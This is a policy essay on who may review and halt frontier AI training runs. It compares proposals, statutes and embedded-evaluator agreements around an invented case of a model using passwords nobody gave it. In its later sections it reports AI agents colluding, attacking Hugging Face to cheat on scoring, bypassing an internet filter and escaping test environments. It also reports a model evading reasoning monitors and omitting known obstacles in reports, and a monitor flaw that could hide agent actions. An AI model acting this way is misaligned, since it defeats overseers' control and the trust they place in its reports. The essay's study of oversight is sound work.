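*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes in more detail who could stop a training run and how. Its proposal would cover developers that have begun or completed training a model with 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards and examine each company against them. Private examiners might eventually help, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

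If the standards failed to keep up with a danger, named senior officials could temporarily halt development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force during the court's review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

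The 40 logs would probably not meet that test. They are evidence that a model opened systems it should not have opened, but not that severe harm was close. ARI's ordinary rules might halt the run more easily. They would require each company to state in its published safety framework the conditions under which it must stop. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants development or deployment to halt until the dispute is resolved.

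If the disagreement between the assessor and the engineers about later training counts as a dispute of this kind, the company has to stop the run until someone settles it. ARI's rule would therefore give a lot of power to anyone entitled to raise a dispute, including an examiner who was mistaken or stubborn.

ARI relies mainly on disclosure to deal with AI-driven research. Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research and how people oversaw it, and would report material changes within four business days.

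### What the European Commission can order

Some of these powers are already law in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents from a developer. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). For these evaluations, it can ask for access to the source code.

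Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. Refusing access for an evaluation can bring the same fine.

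None of these powers clearly covers a model that is still in training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a market restriction has little effect on a model that is not for sale. The Commission may still know about the run, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks arising from development, so a lawyer could argue that the Commission has some authority before release. But it would be hard to justify an order halting the invented run on that basis. The market powers probably would not cover a model that a company used only for its own internal research either.

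### Large firms and newcomers

One objection is that strict rules protect the companies that can afford to follow them. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued after the November essay that rules for the few firms with large legal teams would let those firms write the rules and shut out competitors.

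The thresholds answer part of this objection, since a start-up that spends $20 million a year on training would fall outside both Anthropic's June framework and ARI's blueprint. The rules would still raise costs for a challenger just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. But a waiting period might help challengers, because it would hold back a company with a significantly more capable model while others caught up. ARI would have the regulator set the standards, with advice from the developers, who have the deepest expertise.

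A broader version of the objection is that the whole approach misjudges the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, compares AI to electricity and the internet and recommends making society more resilient. It argues that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. This is a serious argument against halting training runs or limiting the pace of research. It is a weaker argument against the June framework, because governments ground aircraft, which are also a normal technology.

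### The lead over China

Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. An American regulator cannot halt a Chinese training run, so each delay at home could shrink the American lead.

Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, protect model weights better, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, slower American progress might also slow them somewhat. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, at least in pushing the frontier forward.

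Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated would use up a third of a twelve-month lead or two-thirds of a six-month one. Amodei hopes to gain much more time than that while keeping the lead, which would probably require China to slow down too. He considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely, though Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

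### Power in the hands of the state

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A government that can halt a training run could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or demand favours from one it likes.

U.S. officials already have some of this power, without clear rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a model licensing system whose framework the administration had not made public by mid-October. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies had been sued amid allegations that the administration could be using its testing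 framework to hide corruption.

Supporters of a statute can therefore reply that it would constrain officials more than the present arrangement does. Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. ARI would require evidence, a judge's approval within a set time, and a fresh vote in Congress after nine years. These protections depend on courts being quick and competent enough to apply them, and on an administration that obeys their rulings.

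They also depend on how narrowly the law defines the risks. Amodei's November list includes national security, which officials can interpret broadly. ARI's covers harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence operations. A judge could probably tell whether there was substantial evidence that a model was about to cause a serious cyberattack. The judge would find it harder to decide when a model's political persuasiveness had become a threat, and an administration might be tempted to call a model a threat because it criticised the administration.

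## The case for separating those who review from those who decide

The assessor who read the 40 logs could establish what the model did and how sure she is, and a public body with power over the company could decide what to do about it, including whether training continues. People who favour this arrangement want findings to have consequences without making the assessor answer for those consequences.

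### Why split the work

An assessor who can halt the run has to decide whether 40 logs justify idling very expensive hardware, and that may affect how she reads them. She might class a dozen doubtful cases as harmless if she dreads a halt, or count them all as problems if she already thinks the run is dangerous. When someone else decides, she has less reason to do either, and she won't later have to defend a remedy she chose.

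The public body can weigh matters on which the assessor has no special knowledge, such as how useful the model would be, what rivals are doing, and how much risk the public should bear. Its officials, unlike the assessor, also answer to a legislature or an elected government.

Separating reviewers from decision-makers does less to encourage candour. If an engineer knows that a reviewer reports to a body that can stop his training run, he has almost as much reason to keep quiet as if the reviewer could stop it herself.

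### Supervision

Supervision, the banking approach that Wills recommends, takes the final decision away from the company but has the same officials both review and decide. The separation is therefore only partial, though an agency could have one team examine the logs and another decide about the run.

Wills expects supervisors to start by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another, and to use their stronger powers only if they find serious risks. Companies have a reason to show supervisors the logs, because those that share information freely can hope for lighter treatment. He accepts that so much discretion can produce arbitrary decisions, that officials may defer to companies that could pay them far more, and that companies may not know how to comply.

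*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind his proposal, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could succeed. It argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. But if private reviewers and a separate public decider could achieve the goal, supervision would fail the first condition.

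### Reviewers in the company, deciders in government

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, separates the two jobs more fully. In September 2026 he proposed that the US government secure places for third-party evaluators inside the leading companies. The evaluators would read logs, follow internal messages, question executives, investigate incidents and communicate directly with officials. They would have little authority of their own, because "for any further action, the government still needs to make a discrete decision".

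He prefers outsiders to officials partly because he thinks the government lacks the expertise. Outside evaluators also belong to no department, so their knowledge would survive a fight over which department runs AI policy. And he thinks it would be too intrusive for the state to put its own people inside private companies, so he sees third parties as a useful buffer.

Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, so his first version needs no law. A White House official would telephone a company and ask it to let the evaluators look into something, and the company would agree because refusing is risky. In the invented case, the assessor would call an official, who would call the company, and the run might stop within a day. But the company would not know what evidence justifies such a call, or where to complain about a bad one. Leicht calls this situation objectionable and would prefer legislation.

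He also worries that evaluators will become too friendly with their hosts. He expects a government mandate to help, since companies could no longer choose whether to be evaluated, and he suggests rotating them. The government would still have to oversee the evaluators, which takes some of the expertise it lacks.

### Audits with a stated level of confidence

Officials who act on someone else's findings need to know how far to trust them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors check developers' safety and security claims and grade each audit on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

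- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. The best current assessments reach this level, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and has them examine risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.
- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less on trust and to cover the company's systems and processes more fully. It isn't yet feasible.
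- AAL-4 is continuous checking that could rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't yet feasible either.

The hypothetical assessor's work might reach AAL-2 if she also studied how the company makes safety decisions. She could show that the model took passwords in the logs she read, but she couldn't rule out that the company had withheld worse ones. An official could therefore reasonably act on a finding of danger at a low assurance level, but ask for a higher level before accepting a claim of safety.

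Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A clean result from the fourth week of training might be worthless by the seventh. Their auditors cannot issue orders. The paper presents auditing as a complement to regulation, which has to supply standards worth checking and strong incentives to meet them.

### Licensed verifiers

Under licensed verification, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations to judge whether a developer achieves them. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters think legislators understand the systems less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their standards high.

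The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require a developer to retain a licensed verifier if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report simultaneously to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend training, internal use or release if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

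The bill mixes fact-finding with decisions more than this suggests, because a verifier has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about that if one of them valued faster medical research more than the other did.

The bill has not passed, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers. Under a revised summary of 19 November, stricter state laws would stand, but new bill text has not followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu's rival bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident,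 but it covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not apply to the invented run.

Anthropic's draft bill would add a third body. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to decide whether to order a halt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

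### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If the framework in the invented case does not mention passwords, the auditor could find the company fully compliant.

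On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that give an auditor's finding little force unless someone sues. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers, but does not require any company to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers describes a proposal more generous to developers, under which they could have earned a shield from liability. The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports.

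### Insurers with money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers hired by developers. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital, so it has a reason to examine the logs carefully. It can charge more for a risky training run or refuse to cover it. If every insurer refuses and the law forbids uninsured training, the run cannot go ahead.

Insurance works less well when the potential harm is very large. In the earlier example of a run with a 1% chance of disaster, continuing cost the company $2 billion on average and halting cost it $3 billion. If the law required $50 billion of cover on top of what the company itself could pay, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $500 million. Continuing would then cost the company $2.5 billion, still less than halting. The cover would have to exceed $100 billion before halting became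 cheaper. Insurance could work well for accidents that cost a few billion dollars, but someone other than insurers would have to deal with the worst ones.

It also puts review and decision back together, since the insurer both judges the risk and sets the terms. The state makes cover compulsory and sets the amount.

### Who does what

| Design | Who sees | Who judges | Who orders | Who pays | Who hears an appeal |
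|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (Wills) | Public officials | The same officials | The same officials | The state, perhaps through fees | Usually a court |
| Embedded review for government (Leicht) | Third-party evaluators | Evaluators, then officials | The White House, informally at first | Not settled | No set route |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Private auditors | The auditors | Nobody, unless a regulator acts | Usually the company, though the paper wants alternatives | The company can correct factual errors |
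| Licensed verification in general (AI Frontiers) | Licensed verifiers | The verifiers, against outcomes the state sets | The state, if the law allows | Typically the company | Depends on the law |
| Compulsory insurance (AI Frontiers) | Insurers | The insurers | Nobody directly, but the law can forbid uninsured work | The company, through premiums | The company can try another insurer |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | A private auditor | The auditor, then the attorney general | No halting power for the auditor; the attorney general seeks penalties | The company | The courts |
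| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | An auditor, if a company hires one | The auditor | Nobody | The company | No appeal, but a court can weigh the audit in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed verifier | The verifier, then the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | The company | The department first, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | The evaluators, then the Commerce Department | A federal judge | The company | Presumably a higher court |

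### The invented run under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the bill has become law and covers the company, and the assessor works for the company's licensed verifier. With seven weeks of training left, she concludes that the 40 logs invalidate her employer's last report, which found the company's precautions adequate.

The verifier has seven days to send a new report to the company and the Under Secretary. The company then has seven days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. The company must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. This can take up to four weeks. Training can continue throughout, with only three weeks left at the end.

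A faster route applies if the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must then refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. After normally giving the company a chance to fix the problem, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings.

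But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has opened some systems it should have left alone. The verifier would have trouble arguing that this shows a catastrophe is imminent, so the run would probably go on.

An agreed trigger could fill the gap. Before training began, the company and the Commerce Department might have decided that training would pause for 14 days, while officials decided what to do, if the model used passwords that nobody gave it in more than 2% of a random sample of at least 1,000 logs. The assessor found 4%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the true rate is very likely above 2%, and training would pause.

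The reviewer hasn't had to say whether the run should stop. During the pause, the officials read her report, hear the engineers' argument that later training will remove the habit, and decide whether to let the run resume, attach conditions or seek a longer halt. The parties would also have to agree in advance what happens if the officials miss the deadline. The trigger only delays training if the run then resumes automatically, but a slow department could stop a run without deciding to if the pause continues.

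*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* treats using findings to guide development as one of several choices a company has to make about outside reviews. The FRONTIER Act could make that choice binding. It would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and a company could include its trigger in that framework. Ignoring the trigger could cost the company up to $1 million a day, or $14 million for the whole pause, which is little compared with the cost of idle hardware. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

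Triggers have two weaknesses. They cover only the dangers that someone foresaw, and password theft might not have been among them. The company also learns from them exactly what the assessor will count. Training the model until the count falls could teach it to hide the habit, which is what she originally feared.

### Delay at the handover

The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for the verifier and the company but none for the Secretary to act on a referral, so an urgent warning could go unanswered for the rest of the run. A trigger with an automatic pause reduces this danger, at least for the problems it covers.

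Delay can hurt the company too. A 45-day provisional order would use up most of the seven weeks in which the company had planned to finish training. The company could ask for a hearing, but the department that issued the order would run the hearing and could take 30 days to decide. The courts could not review the order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft would involve a judge before the halt, which protects the company better but adds a step when the danger is urgent.

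### Who takes the blame

If the run goes ahead and ends badly, the verifier can say it reported the logs, the Secretary can say nobody called the danger imminent, and the company can say the government knew and did not object.

The bill makes this easier. It protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. They can still lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless they show that they identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and the company failed to carry it out. The rule rewards useful warnings, but it also gives nervous verifiers a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, and the 40 logs could get lost in a long list of minor fixes.

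The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order, but the bill requires no explanation for declining to act on a referral. A duty to respond would make as much sense for an official who lets the run continue after a warning as it does for a company.

### Depending on the reviewer's reading

Officials who can't interpret the logs have to rely on the assessor's reading of them. Whether the 2% trigger is met can depend on how she classifies doubtful cases. If 25 of her 40 logs turned out to involve passwords that the task instructions had permitted, the rate would be 1.5% and the run would continue. If officials always accept her count, she has much of the power that the split was supposed to keep from her, without the public accountability. If they overrule her without understanding the evidence, they may be deciding on political grounds.

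The bill helps somewhat by letting the Under Secretary require another assessment to check a finding, and by letting the department publish its own methods, which it must then apply before imposing a final order. Both provisions require people who can do the work. Leicht responds to a similar worry by arguing that overseeing evaluators is still a bit easier than overseeing training runs. That seems right, but overseeing evaluators could still be hard.

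The Secretary can also issue an order without a referral from a verifier. This helps if a verifier has become too friendly with a company, but it also lets an official who wants to punish a company act without an independent finding. A law could require both a reviewer's finding and an official's decision, but then a captured reviewer could block a necessary halt.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

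AI Frontiers' main objection to licensed verification is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Illinois forbids payment that depends on an audit's results, and California's designated verifiers cannot accept it either. These rules stop a company from paying directly for a favourable finding, but not from hiring a different verifier the next year. Probably fewer than ten companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for needing a verifier, so losing one client could seriously hurt a verifier's business.

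Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, argues for competition among verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Such competition would work well if bad judgment showed up quickly, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might win clients for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would have the government examine each year how independent the verifiers are, which might reveal the problem sooner.

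Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying for audits. The government could go further by assigning a verifier to each company and paying the verifiers from a common fund. A company could then no longer replace a strict verifier, but the verifier's income would depend on the department that receives its findings. The verifier might hesitate to report that a company is doing well if the department dislikes that company.

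## Whether findings without power change what developers do

The Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine a developer they had no authority over. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents at once on a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given exercises that were impossible as written. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so they could cheat.

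Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published these findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and one for Redwood Research.

### What the investigators could study

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents worked together, and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also did not cover a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure.

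According to The Decoder, METR said such investigations should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's countermeasures would address those causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report gave the public those facts sooner, but it could not establish whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

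Within the agreed scope, the investigators got much of what they asked for. On their first visit, they worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 by their third visit, in mid-August. It also raised the limits on their use of its models for analysis, and nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. OpenAI had no obligation to do any of this, so the investigators' criticism was enough to improve the evidence.

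OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

The company had made its most important decisions before they arrived. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage in the system they used to install software. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused several evaluations, and replaced the compromised system on 6 July. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon.

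After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, encrypted it and closed it to research. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

### What caused the pauses

OpenAI's larger pauses came later. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning for models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

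The report of 26 August cannot have caused a pause announced eight days earlier. OpenAI had already received private drafts, though, and those may have contributed, as may the bad publicity and OpenAI's own investigation, which was still going on. The large run restarted two days after the report came out, but the dates alone cannot show whether OpenAI was waiting for the report or the timing was a coincidence.

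News reports give different causes for OpenAI's September pause. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. The Associated Press connected it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations start with the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents, and either could be true even if no outside evaluator had found anything.

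Internal testing is the most likely reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within what it had been authorized to do in the company's own tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). But lawmakers, journalists and OpenAI's own staff were watching closely when the company read those results. With less scrutiny, a bad test might have led to a shorter delay.

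OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its own test results for that model are mixed. According to the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI added safeguards and went ahead with the release. Even when a company acts on its own test results, it still decides how bad they must be to stop a release.

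Some changes are slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. This is OpenAI's own measure, and it cannot separate the effect of the incident from the effect of having outsiders describe it in public. An embarrassing accident would probably lead a company to reassign staff even if METR did not write about it.

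### A repair that outsiders prompted

A less famous exercise shows a much clearer link between finding and action. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using.

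No one had to order OpenAI to make the repairs. It wants its monitoring to work, the flaws were specific, and fixing them was presumably much less disruptive than stopping a training run. The assessor in the hypothetical case could expect a similar response if she reported that the company's monitor had missed the 40 logs. Her advice to halt the run would be much harder to accept, because the company would lose weeks of work over a danger that its engineers think will go away.

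METR and Redwood had not verified that the repairs work, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim that they do. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they said they expected more openness in future.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, differ a good deal from one another:

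- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test the claims about subversion described earlier, and will publish two reports. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.
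- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, training logs and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have agreed only in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
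- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment after the main stage of training. It can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides. The two intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire's debugging work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

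In September, Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Unlike the assessors, employees usually stay longer than six weeks and can ask a colleague a question without checking whether the company has approved the conversation. But few outsiders have previously seen unreleased checkpoints or a model's unedited reasoning, and some of the assessors will see both.

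Thezvi identifies a bigger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job Amodei gave evaluators when he proposed embedding them. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which are much vaguer than Altman's promise. It also says that the assessments are a first phase and that nobody has yet settled standards for this kind of work.

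Transluce's terms show that a single clause can keep findings from the public. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the company in the invented case had the same clause and never released its model, the assessor could take her 40 logs to the directors but could not publish them.

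The terms Transluce has listed do not require OpenAI to reply to the findings. OpenAI might well reply anyway, but if it does not, readers could have trouble telling whether it rejected a recommendation or never considered it.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. According to CNBC (2026), Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work because it considers the work urgent, but thinks pooled or government sources should fund it in the long run. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it had not yet worked out what the evaluators could see or how they would report.

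A METR team has since begun work at Anthropic with access the company describes as employee-like, which is closer to what Amodei pledged. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating several incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of real organizations. A critical report from METR would test Anthropic's openness better than anything Faculty has yet had the chance to write, because Accenture has a business relationship to protect.

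### The dispute over publication

Evaluators' rights to publish changed several times in 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. In August, the Hugging Face report could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

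Reuters reports that the parties to the early October talks discussed two rules to prevent leaks. Employees of the developer would observe embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. The second rule would be hard on small organizations such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It would also limit comparison, since an evaluator who has seen two companies' safeguards can notice what one of them lacks.

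One person told Reuters that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic's arrangement with METR for Claude Opus 5.5 was a compromise of sorts, in which Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary and METR approved the final text.

The evaluators therefore got better terms without any power to require them, but the companies can offer worse terms next year. The terms improved when the companies had publicly promised editorial independence and reporters were asking about it.

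### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he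 had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies describes him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but does not describe the breach. In the statement, OpenAI also denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that.

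Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company can have good reasons not to publish the details of an employee's misconduct, but a company without good reasons would also benefit from staying silent. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but this has not happened so far, since METR has one of the November agreements.

The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. But an engineer who has watched three colleagues leave, and does not know exactly what they did, would be sensible to say less to an assessor, who would then have fewer findings for anyone to act on.

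### Meta's Oversight Board

The record of AI evaluators in its present form is only a few months old, so this section also considers two bodies that have been advising for longer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, which Meta has to respond to but can refuse.

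Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The 75% figure is the Board's own count, and Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board.

The three-quarters figure may overstate how far Meta follows the Board's advice. Adoption "in part" can mean anything from nearly all of a proposal to a token gesture, and the Board has some interest in looking influential. The mix of easy and hard recommendations matters even more. Suppose 150 of 300 recommendations asked for little more than a clearer definition or a published explanation, and Meta adopted all of them. It would then need to adopt only 75 of the other 150 to reach 75% overall. Its adoption rate for the harder changes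 would be 50%, and its rate of full adoption for them would be lower still if some of those 75 were partial. A board concerned about its adoption rate could also raise it by asking for less.

An adoption rate also counts changes Meta would have made anyway. A fairer measure would count how often Meta made burdensome changes it had previously resisted, though someone would have to judge each case.

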